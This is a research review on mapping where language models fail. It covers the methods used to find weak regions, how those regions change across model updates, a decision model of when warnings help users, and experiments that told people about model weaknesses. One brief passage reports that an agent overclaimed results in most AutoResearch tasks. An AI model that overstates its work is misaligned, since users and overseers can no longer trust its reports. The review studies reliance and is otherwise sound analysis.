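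The simplest method, giving GPT-4o all the questions the tested model got wrong and asking what they had in common, did best overall. Stringham and colleagues put its scores close to 4, which is a little high. Its basic version averaged 3.6 across seven combinations of model and subject, with scores from 2.9 to 4.5. IntegrAI, which they adapted to look only at the model's errors, averaged 2.9 and never scored above 3.25. Vague descriptions may therefore explain part of the disappointing result with users.

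These scores also don't penalize false alarms. They measure only whether a method found the known weak spots, so a method that also listed ten nonexistent ones would score just as well. A deployer that published such a list would steer people away from good answers. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge the full set of descriptions.

### Tests on models from 2026

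*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A language model reads a sample from half of a benchmark's questions and proposes ways to divide them, such as by topic or type of reasoning, without seeing how any model answered. TIDE then checks the models' results and keeps the division that best separates each model's right answers from its wrong ones and best shows how the models differ. It repeats this inside each group, which produces a tree of narrower and narrower regions. It then uses the other half of the questions to check whether the weak regions are still weak.

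Chen and colleagues ranked each model's weak regions by severity in both halves of the data, and the rankings mostly agreed. The correlation was between 0.70 and 1.00, where 1 means the same order. Values of exactly 0.80 and 1.00 recur, which suggests that some rankings had only four or five regions. An older method that groups questions by the similarity of their text found regions where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 12 points below its average on college-level questions, but the order of those regions in one half barely predicted their order in the other.

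How weak the regions were depended heavily on the benchmark. The error ratios below follow from the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4: overall, weak regions | Error ratio | Claude Opus 4.6: overall, weak regions | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (college-level exams) | 85%, 80% | 0.26 | 86%, 85% | 0.18 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 73%, 41% | 1.46 | 91%, 72% | 0.40 |
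| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79%, 70% | 0.42 | 78%, 68% | 0.48 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 90%, 82% | 0.22 | 93%, 77% | 0.30 |

GPT-5.4's weak regions in reasoning puzzles are worth warning users about, since it got most of those questions wrong. There is hardly anything to warn them about on college-level exams, which come closest to the questions that doctors and lawyers ask. All four benchmarks consist of single questions in English, so the results provide little evidence about long conversations or the languages where older and smaller models struggle.

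The narrower findings need more caution. On contract law, GPT-5.4 scored 88.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%; on anatomy, Claude led by 81.0% to 61.9%. These percentages fit groups of 18 and 21 questions, so the differences would be two answers in law and four in anatomy. They are also among the largest differences in many comparisons, and the largest differences are the most likely to be inflated by chance. The contract law result is therefore weak evidence for a law firm choosing between the two models.

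A developer might save work by predicting a new model's weak spots from those of other models. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 questions mainly by which of 18 models had failed them, and slightly by topic. Saban left out one model at a time, found the remaining model most like it, and predicted that the two would fail on the same groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.74 for assuming the model would fail wherever most others did.

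Turning these groups into advice is harder, because questions that the same models fail may have little else in common. A second AI model checked a sample of questions from an earlier version of the groups and classified only 54.7% as fitting their group's label. The figure was 93% for arithmetic and 30% for parts of the largest group. A user who relied on such labels would often misjudge whether a question fell inside a failure region.

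The grading may also be unreliable. In Saban's data, 455 of 500 MMLU questions were failed by at least one of four recent commercial models, and usually by all four. Yet Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, one of those four, answered 88.7% of MMLU questions correctly. Some of the groups may therefore reflect grading errors rather than model failures. These errors might not lower the prediction score, and could even raise it, because a faulty grader makes similar mistakes about similar models. Saban also does not claim that a map built from weaker models would work for much stronger ones.

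### Predicting one error at a time

A failure region is a whole kind of question marked as risky. Other researchers try to predict, before the model answers a particular question, whether it will get that question wrong. A deployer could use such a prediction to trigger a warning about that question, but could not put it in a help page or teach it during onboarding.

In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) predicted a language model's errors from the probabilities it assigns to the words in a question. A low probability means the model did not expect the word, which may be a sign that it has misunderstood. They tested this on sentences with idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

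For the smallest models, the method often scored above 70, but cruder signals usually did about as well, probably because these models were wrong so often that their errors were easy to predict. With models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards, the method never scored above 50 on four of the five datasets, though it beat the cruder signals, many of which scored zero. On the fifth dataset, both the method and the cruder signals scored much higher.

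Models are inconsistent at predicting their own failures. *RPRA* (2026) had models forecast how a judge would grade their answers. The forecasts' accuracy varied widely between datasets, and smaller models did no better than guessing, or worse. Because the kind of question mattered so much, the researchers then gave each model a "report card" of its past performance, which is close to a failure map written for the model instead of the user. This suggests that a deployer that wants to warn users about individual answers may still need to measure failure regions first.

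### How a map ages

Developers update their models often, and a new version can score better on average while making errors the old one didn't. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies these "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

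*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often model updates introduce new errors in judging whether a search result is relevant. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5, the figure was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Deployers write their own prompts, so two companies that install the same update could get different new errors.

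The most important question for a map is whether the flips cluster in regions that used to be safe. Chen and colleagues found a possible case between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Overall accuracy on reading and arithmetic questions differed by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on calculations with large numbers fell by 41.2 points. If that region had 17 questions, as the percentage suggests, the drop would amount to seven answers, which is enough to justify a retest but not a warning. The swings between two versions of Claude Opus in *PhysicianBench* were based on similarly small numbers.

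If an update mostly broke answers that the old model had been unsure of, a map of the old model's failures would still show roughly where the new version fails. Sheng and Lu tested whether updates follow this pattern, using open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found it only partly true, and less so on harder tasks. They also compared several warning signs, including the new version's confidence and how much its output differed from the old version's, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. Most of these signs require access to a model's inner workings, which commercial developers do not give their customers.

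So a deployer has to test again after each update. Retesting need not take many questions if it only has to show whether the pattern has changed. In Saban's data, 50 questions spread across the groups recovered the ranking of a model's weak spots with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions, though the doubts about the grading apply here too. Fifty questions are far too few to estimate the error rate in any one region.

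### Whether better models leave anything to map

A map of failure regions is useful only if errors cluster. In school mathematics, GPT-4o's errors clustered less than GPT-3.5-turbo's. If this trend continues, the remaining errors could be too scattered for a short list to cover many of them.

The 2026 results partly support this. Chen and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks, and the combined weak regions reached an error ratio of 0.5 in only six of the 20 model-benchmark pairs. Three of those six involved Qwen-Plus and none involved Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude came close on reading and arithmetic, where it got about one in three answers wrong in its weak regions and about one in five overall. Individual regions may be worse than these combined figures. A hospital could still have weak regions to report if it chose a lower cutoff, but it would then be warning people about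 answers that are mostly right.

Agents may have weaknesses that no list of topics would capture. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorted the mistakes that eight models made on 100 research tasks. For Claude Sonnet 5, the most common pattern, labelled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", appeared in 82 of the tasks, and overclaiming appeared in 77. Mistakes this common hardly depend on the kind of task, so a user would gain more from a list of things to check every time than from a list of tasks to avoid.

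The strongest sign that failures are scattered comes from coding. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) examined about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge described each failure, and a program sorted the descriptions into 538 categories. No more than 1,033 sessions had failed, an average of fewer than two per category. Broader categories would have made the failures look less scattered, and these categories group failures by kind of mistake rather than kind of request. Even so, a map with 538 entries would be too long to be useful.

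Li and colleagues estimate how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has recorded yet, rather than trying to list every failure. Naturalists face a similar problem when they estimate whether the next animal they see will belong to a new species. If new species keep turning up, many more are probably still out there. The method sets an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee.

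The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a session containing an unseen kind of failure was below 10%. A version that relied mostly on automated grading needed only 896 carefully checked labels, but it used 8,943 sessions. Only about 15% of sessions contained any failure, so even if the chance is below 10%, most future failures could be of kinds nobody has seen.

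A deployer could publish such a figure beside its map to tell users how much the map may leave out. But the figure does not measure how harmful the failures are. Li and colleagues point out that any test based on sampling can miss a rare failure with severe consequences.

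## A decision model: when knowing the weak spots helps

Even a complete and accurate failure map can be useless to a user who has nothing better than the model to turn to. Its value also depends on whether she can recognise the queries it covers and how careful she is with the rest. Simple arithmetic shows how a correct map can leave people with fewer right answers than no map.

### The value of a perfect map

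Suppose a user settles every query either by following the model or by using her best alternative, such as working alone or asking a colleague. Appropriate reliance then means following the model only in regions where it is more accurate than the alternative. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* to people who hand whole decisions to a machine. Their user sorts cases into categories she can tell apart and hands over a category only if she expects the machine to do better in it than she would. They assume she already knows, from experience or from other users, in which categories the machine does better. A failure map is another way to give her that knowledge.

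Treat everything outside the failure regions as one more region. For each region $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of the queries, $m_g$ the model's accuracy and $a_g$ the accuracy of the alternative. Compared with following the model everywhere, a perfect map raises the share of right answers by

$$V = \sum_{g:\, a_g > m_g} w_g\,(a_g - m_g)$$

The sum includes only regions where the alternative is better than the model, so a region where the model does poorly but the user does worse adds nothing.

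In a made-up example, a user has 1,000 queries, 100 of them inside the model's failure region. The model is right on 50% of those and on 95% of the other 900. Working alone, the user is right 75% of the time on both kinds. If she always follows the model, she gets 855 + 50 = 905 right. If she has a perfect map of the failure region, she follows the model outside it and works alone inside it, and gets 855 + 75 = 930 right. The formula gives the same gain of 25 per 1,000, since 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.025.

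A specialist who is right 92% of the time, by contrast, would do better to ignore the model (920 right) than to follow it everywhere (905). A map shows her where the model is safe to use. If she follows the model outside the weak region and works alone inside it, she gets 947 right.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) calls the value of a perfect map the "cost of blindness", meaning what users lose because they cannot screen out tasks where relying on the model does more harm than good. Gans proves that this loss shrinks as the model becomes more reliable. In the example, raising the model's accuracy inside the region from 50% to 70% would reduce the map's benefit from 25 extra right answers to 5, and at 75% the map would add none.

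An out-of-date map can do harm. Suppose the developer repairs the region and the model is now right on 95% of queries everywhere. A user who still avoids the region gets 930 of 1,000 queries right instead of 950. She may never learn of the repair, because she no longer sees the model's answers there. Gans calls this an "abstention trap". So a deployer that publishes a map also needs to announce when a region is fixed.

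### Recognising the region

So far the user has known exactly which queries fall inside the region. Suppose instead that she recognises 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the queries outside, and that she works alone on everything she flags:

| Queries | What she does | Number | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, recognised | Works alone | 60 | 45 |
| Inside, missed | Follows the model | 40 | 20 |
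| Outside, wrongly flagged | Works alone | 90 | 67.5 |
| Outside, not flagged | Follows the model | 810 | 769.5 |

The total is 902 right answers, three fewer than with no map, because she gains 15 inside the region and loses 18 outside it. Even a 10% false-flag rate outweighs the gain here, since there are nine times as many queries outside the region as inside.

To find the break-even point, let $r$ be the share of inside queries that she recognises and $f$ the share of outside queries that she wrongly flags. Each recognised query gains her 0.25 of a right answer on average (0.75 − 0.50), and each false flag costs her 0.20 (0.95 − 0.75). Her net gain is

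$$100 \times 0.25\,r - 900 \times 0.20\,f = 25r - 180f$$

This is positive only if $r$ is more than 7.2 times $f$. With $r$ at 60%, $f$ must be below 15/180, or about 8.3%. Even if she recognised every query inside the region, she would have to flag fewer than about 13.9% of those outside.

The same threshold follows from signal detection theory, which engineers use to set alarms. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the odds against the event by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss. Here that is 9 × 0.20/0.25 = 7.2. The threshold is harder to meet for narrow regions. If the region held only 2% of queries, the odds would be 49 to 1, and a user who recognised 60% of them could wrongly flag only about 1.5% of the others. A narrow region may be easier to recognise,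 but it would have to be much easier to make up for this. The arithmetic is the same for a case-level warning, except that software does the recognising.

True information can make someone worse off if she uses it poorly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that information never has negative value for a person who uses it optimally, since she can always ignore it. In the example, 90 of the 150 queries that the user flags are false alarms, and the model is right on 77% of the 150, slightly more often than she is. She would do best to follow the model on those too, but to realize this she would have to know how bad her own flags are, and people seem to be poor at judging that. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones.

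Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to diagnose such losses. Their baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the human, which is 905 here. Their benchmark is the best result that a perfectly rational person could get from the same information, which is 930 if the user has only the region to go on. She falls 28 short of that. To see why, imagine someone who also works alone on 150 queries but chooses them perfectly, taking all 100 inside the region and 50 outside. That person gets 920. So 10 of the 28 lost answers come from following the model too rarely, and 18 come from overruling it on the wrong queries. (Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree; the example simplifies this.)

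A reanalysis of an experiment with questions from a law school admission test found that people followed the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general disclaimer would not fix that, but a map of the AI's weak spots might, if people could apply it.

### Who or what the user falls back on

With the same model, the map's value also depends on the user's alternative. A lay user who is right only 40% of the time should follow the model even inside the region. If she treats the map as an instruction to avoid the model there, she gets 895 queries right, ten fewer than with no map. If she can refer those queries to a professional who is right 90% of the time, the total rises to 945.

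| Alternative | Accuracy | Perfect recognition | 60% recognised, 10% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user alone | 40% | 895 | 850 |
| User in the main example | 75% | 930 | 902 |
| Referral to a professional | 90% | 945 | 925 |

(Following the model everywhere gives 905 in every row.)

Referral also makes recognition errors much less harmful, because a professional does nearly as well as the model on queries that the user flags by mistake. With 60% recognition, the false-flag rate could reach 53% before the map did harm. But the errors still take up the professional's time, with 150 referrals producing about 20 extra right answers, compared with 100 referrals producing 40 if recognition were perfect.

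The 40% figure is plausible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 lay people worked through medical scenarios. Those given a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual resources. Such users would probably gain far more from a warning that sends them to a pharmacist or a nurse than from one that leaves them on their own.

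An alternative can also be less accurate inside the region than on average, because questions that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If the user in the main example is right on only 55% of the queries inside the region, she gains 5 right answers from a perfect map instead of 25.

She can also check the model's answer instead of starting from scratch. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats checking as a separate choice from working alone or accepting the answer unchecked, and one that takes its own effort. If she can correct 60% of the model's errors inside the region without spoiling any right answers, she gets 80 of the 100 queries right, compared with 75 alone. In that case, "check these answers" is better advice than "do not use the model here".

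### Less checking everywhere else

Users check some answers even without a map. Suppose that without one, the user in the main example catches and corrects 9 of the model's 45 errors outside the region, which gives her 914 right answers. With the map, she regards everything outside the region as safe and catches none of those errors. She still gets 930 right answers, but the gain from the map falls from 25 to 16.

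The gain may be even smaller than 16, because someone who catches a fifth of the errors outside the region would probably catch some inside it without the map. If she caught a fifth there too, she would have 924 right answers without the map, and the map would add only 6.

She need not be careless to behave like this. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to spend on checking, where the benefit of a given amount of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. A user without a map knows only that the model is wrong on 9.5% of queries overall. If she learns from a map that the error rate is 5% outside the region and 50% inside it, her expected benefit from checking nearly halves outside and rises about fivefold inside. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al.,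 2022) likewise treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit.

In Huang and colleagues' model, a small difference in ability can switch a worker from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. If the implied truth effect carries over from labelled news to AI answers, it could add to the problem, because users would trust unflagged answers more than the error rate justifies. Publishing the error rate both inside and outside the flagged region might limit this.

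### Unequal errors and the cost of time

Counting right answers treats every error as equally bad. Suppose an error inside the region does more harm, as it might if the region covers children's doses. With the imperfect recognition described earlier, the map prevents 15 errors inside the region and causes 18 outside, so it breaks even when an inside error is 1.2 times as harmful as an outside one. If an inside error is four times as harmful, the map is clearly worth having.

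Medicine has an established version of this calculation. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is then the share of patients it correctly flags minus a quarter of the share it wrongly flags. A hospital could ask its clinicians for a similar threshold to decide how many false flags a warning may produce.

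Time matters as well. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a right answer a value of 1 and a wrong one a cost of $\beta$, and charge the user $\lambda$ for solving the task herself. If she is right with probability $a$, she should accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Suppose that, for the user who is right 75% of the time, the effort of solving a task offsets half the value of a right answer ($\lambda = 0.5$). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good ($\beta = 1$), the threshold is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The model's accuracy inside the failure region just meets this threshold, so the map doesn't help her. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good ($\beta = 9$), the threshold rises to 0.70 and she should solve those tasks herself.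 The same map entry could therefore be useless to someone planning a holiday but valuable to someone prescribing a drug.

Counting the user's time also makes false flags more harmful, because each one takes effort as well as reducing accuracy. With $\beta = 9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the break-even false-flag rate falls from 8.3% to 5.3%.

### What experiments need to measure

An experiment that reports only the final number of right answers cannot show why a map helped or failed. A total of 902 could mean that people did not recognise the region, or that they recognised it and had nothing better to fall back on. The first problem calls for a clearer description and the second for referral. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure:

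- **The region's share of real queries.** Benchmarks can mislead here. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long one.
- **Accuracy inside and outside the region, for the model and for the alternative.** Guo and colleagues' method requires people to answer each question before they see the AI's answer. The model's score alone is not enough either. In the medical trial, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested without users.
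- **Recognition and response.** Researchers need the share of inside queries that people recognise and the share of outside queries that they wrongly flag. They also need to record what people do next, since someone can recognise a risky query and follow the model anyway.
- **Checking inside and outside the region, with and without the map.** Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempts to check separately from successful checks, and both separately from doubt and reliance.
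- **The time people spend and the harm that each kind of error does.**

Few experiments come close to testing this. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. None varied the type of content to see whether people examine answers more closely in a category they know is risky.

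## Experiments that told people where a model fails

In a handful of experiments, telling people where a model tends to fail helped them on some tasks and made no measurable difference on others. The clearest gain, about five percentage points, followed a training session in which people practised on examples from each region. Nearly all the participants were online workers doing a short task for a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence about a radiologist or lawyer who uses such a model every day.

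### What people learn from experience

People who work with a model for long enough might discover where it fails without being told. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game in *Beyond Accuracy* to test how easily people do this. Objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Players could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. The defects followed a random rule, so the only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

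In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One player first learned to avoid small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. On average, players earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, marked the failures than when two did. They generally earned less when each object had more features.

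The pattern also had to be consistent. When Marvin was always right outside its failure region, players got steadily better at choosing when to accept its advice, even if it was right on 15% or 30% of the objects inside. But when Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside, players hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round. This was partly because accepting Marvin's advice outside the region was then worth only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4.

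Real models always make some errors outside their failure regions, so their users face the harder version of the game. A written description of where the model fails would spare them from working out the pattern from scattered mistakes, which is a reason to provide one. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether such a description helps. They also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players from the analysis, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than the players who remained.

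### Notes on individual answers

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 online workers 30 items to label in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third of the participants worked alone, and a third saw an AI's answers. The rest saw the same answers plus a warning, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever an item belonged to one of two groups on which the AI performed poorly.

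The AI was a mock-up, which let the researchers choose its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak group and one of five in the other. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker. Participants read that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 items.

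The conditions for a warning were nearly ideal. Seven of the AI's eight errors (88%) were in the weak groups, and every note appeared on the right item.

People who had the notes were more accurate than people who worked alone on two of the three tasks, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points on hotel reviews and by up to 16 on birds. They did not do better on satellite images, because people working alone already got about 90% right. People with notes were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without notes on any of the three tasks. But the groups had at most 25 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

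When people given an AI's answers and notes on where it fails outperform people working alone, that is weak evidence for the notes, because most of the improvement may come from the answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles called RAVEN, while people with an AI solved 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding explanations or confidence figures to the AI's answers produced no significant further gain.

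The notes helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's mostly wrong answers without a note did worse on these birds than people who had no AI. People who also saw the note did significantly better than those who saw the answers alone. They could evidently tell the two species apart, and the note kept them from giving up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. The notes made no significant difference on the wrens.

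On hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference in either weak group. This is surprising because a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the reader should choose the opposite answer for those reviews. Anyone who did this for both weak groups and followed the AI otherwise would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Following the AI throughout would have given 22, and participants averaged less than that even with the notes. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. Telling them to pick the other answer might have worked better, though that only makes sense when there are two options.

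Most of the gain on reviews came from the 20 ordinary items. On those items, people with notes beat people working alone by 10 to 31 points, and people with the AI but no notes beat people working alone by 3 to 24 points. The ranges overlap heavily, so it is uncertain how much the notes added. Cabrera and colleagues think people rely on an AI more if its errors seem confined to a few known groups.

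In the decision model, this drop in checking elsewhere can shrink a map's benefit. Here, less checking would have helped, because the AI was right on 95% of the ordinary reviews, while people working alone averaged 56% across all the reviews. If there had been a third group of reviews on which the AI did poorly, and nobody had found it, the extra trust would have been harmful.

People may also need practice with case-level warnings. On hotel reviews, people given notes started out no more accurate than people who had only the AI, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is tentative.

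### When the warning is only a number

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, left out the description. They asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, job and education. Most participants also saw the judgement of an AI that was right on 80% of the cases. For one group, each judgement came with the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals". A second program estimated this accuracy by sorting people according to where the AI had erred before. Another group saw the AI's confidence in each answer instead.

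Participants were not told what the similar individuals behind the accuracy figure had in common, so they didn't have to match a case to a description. This also meant they couldn't learn a rule to use elsewhere.

People averaged 81.5% with the group accuracy figure, 82.5% with the confidence figure, 79.0% with the AI's answer only and 78.0% without AI. People shown either figure scored significantly higher than those without AI, but the researchers recruited the people without AI as a separate batch, so the groups may have differed from the start. They report no test of whether people shown either figure outscored those who saw only the AI's answer. Someone who followed the AI on every case would have scored 80%.

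The more useful result is how people reacted to good and bad figures. The researchers picked the AI's errors so that the figure was suitably low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, the odds that people followed it changed as follows:

| Situation | Group accuracy shown | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.2 times | 2.1 times |
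| AI wrong, figure low | 0.55 times | 0.61 times |
| AI wrong, figure misleadingly high | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |

If someone would otherwise follow wrong advice half the time, seeing a low group accuracy figure would cut that rate to about 36%, and seeing a misleadingly high one would raise it to about 65%. (The differences between the two kinds of figure were not significant.) Wrongly telling users that a model is reliable in some area can therefore do more harm than telling them nothing. This is a real risk because the program that produced the group figures was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's errors.

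People given a correct figure still have to decide what to do about it. The readers of hotel reviews, for example, learned that the AI was probably wrong and did no better. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, address this gap by adding guidance about capabilities to a display of the model's uncertainty. They argue that research has focused on what is technically available and often overlooked what people need.

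### Training before use

Mozannar and colleagues built an onboarding course with one lesson for each region that their program IntegrAI had found. In each lesson, the trainee answers an example with the AI's answer in view, then learns whether their own answer and the AI's were right. The trainee then reads a description of the region and advice to use or ignore the AI there, sees how accurate people and the AI are in it, and can browse more examples. At the end, the course repeats the lessons that the trainee got wrong.

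The course was tested on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered exam questions from MMLU and saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some people received recommendations, either with the course or instead of it. For each item in a known region, the recommendation told them whether to rely on the AI or ignore it, and described the region.

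| What people had | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI and practice without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

The rise from 77.2% to 82.6% was the only significant gain over having the AI alone after correction for multiple comparisons. Trained people were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph compared with 7.8.

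It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. The people in the last row practised with feedback on examples from regions that a different program had found, but they never read a description of a region. Mozannar and colleagues take this group's failure to significantly beat untrained people as a sign that the full course did more than familiarise people with the task. But the two trained groups were only 2.2 points apart, and with about 50 people in each, chance could easily produce a gap that size. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

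On exam questions, onboarding had no measurable effect. Based on the decision model, one possible reason is that people working alone got barely half of these questions right, so many of them had nothing better to fall back on even where the AI was weak. Mozannar and colleagues also blame the AI's explanations, which were convincing whether or not the answer was right. Stringham and colleagues later found that the descriptions themselves were often vague. The margins of error run from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four, so the experiment could not rule out a small effect in either direction.

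People who received recommendations without onboarding had an accuracy of 81.4% on traffic lights and 69.8% on exam questions. Neither was a significant change after correction, but the five-point fall on exam questions is still a reason to test case-level messages before adding them. People who received the recommendations also took about 30 seconds per question, compared with 24 for people who had only the AI's answers.

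These results are often hard to apply to a help page or system card, because every participant began by reading a similar document. This card described the AI's training data, its overall accuracy and the groups of cases on which its accuracy was unusually high or low. The experiment therefore compared the card plus lessons with the card alone. If people had already learned most of what they needed from the card, the lessons could have added little. Measuring the card's own effect would have required a group that never saw it.

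### A second look with a different measure

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lessons on exam questions had taught people something, but that accuracy was the wrong measure of it. They showed 20 people 20 questions and asked whether they would use the AI for each one, would not, or were unsure. They then taught the participants the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, and repeated the 20 questions in a new order.

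After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting where the AI would fail. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points and the others by 11, so the lessons may be most helpful to people who know little about language models. Some participants still predicted as few as 25% of the outcomes correctly.

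This result is encouraging but uncertain, because nobody took the test twice without the lesson in between. People might do better the second time because they have already thought about the questions. They might also become warier of AI in general. A general lesson can change behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had accepted a vague prompt asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after a workshop on AI literacy, compared with 28% for students who had not attended. To find out what a failure map adds, researchers would need to compare it with a general lesson of the same length.

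The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues planned to recruit online workers, but in a pilot with six of them, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task, for instance by assuming they could look things up. Rewriting the instructions did not solve the problem, and only two of six responses seemed trustworthy. The researchers instead recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends, who could ask questions when they were confused. The failed pilot may be more relevant than the main experiment to a company with millions of customers.

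### Matching a question to a description

People can remember a rule perfectly and still apply it to the wrong questions. The results for individual subjects suggest that this happened often. The figures below are the share of correct predictions about whether the AI would fail:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
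| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Results improved in ten subjects, and the descriptions named nine of them. Results got worse in four others, where Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the question. The collapse on moral scenarios shows how a lesson can turn a fair guess into a confident mistake. It may be due to a single confusing question, though, since there were only 20 questions in total, about one per subject.

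The researchers included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, to test whether people would apply the rules too broadly. The share of correct predictions on these questions rose from 0% before the lesson to 63% after it. The size of this improvement is hard to interpret because 0% is far below what guessing would produce.

Software can match questions to descriptions of the AI's weaknesses so that users don't have to, but a vague description still causes trouble. Mozannar and colleagues print an example screen with a question about which trait a child is likely to inherit from his father. The AI correctly chooses a gap between the teeth, but the recommendation on the screen is to ignore the AI because it is often wrong on a mix of topics ranging from algebra and biology to public relations. A user who followed this advice would reject a right answer and learn nothing from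 the message about when to be careful next time.

Regions can also overlap. When a question falls in several of IntegrAI's regions, the program uses a majority vote to determine whether to recommend the AI. People have no such procedure when they remember two rules with opposite advice, and none of these experiments tested what they do then.

Descriptions seem easiest to apply when they name something users can see in their own question. The game with Marvin used shape, size and colour, and the groups of hotel reviews on which the model did poorly were defined by length and punctuation. A description could also name a language, a court or a patient's age. "Questions that require complex reasoning" would be harder to apply, because users often cannot tell how much reasoning a question needs until they have answered it.

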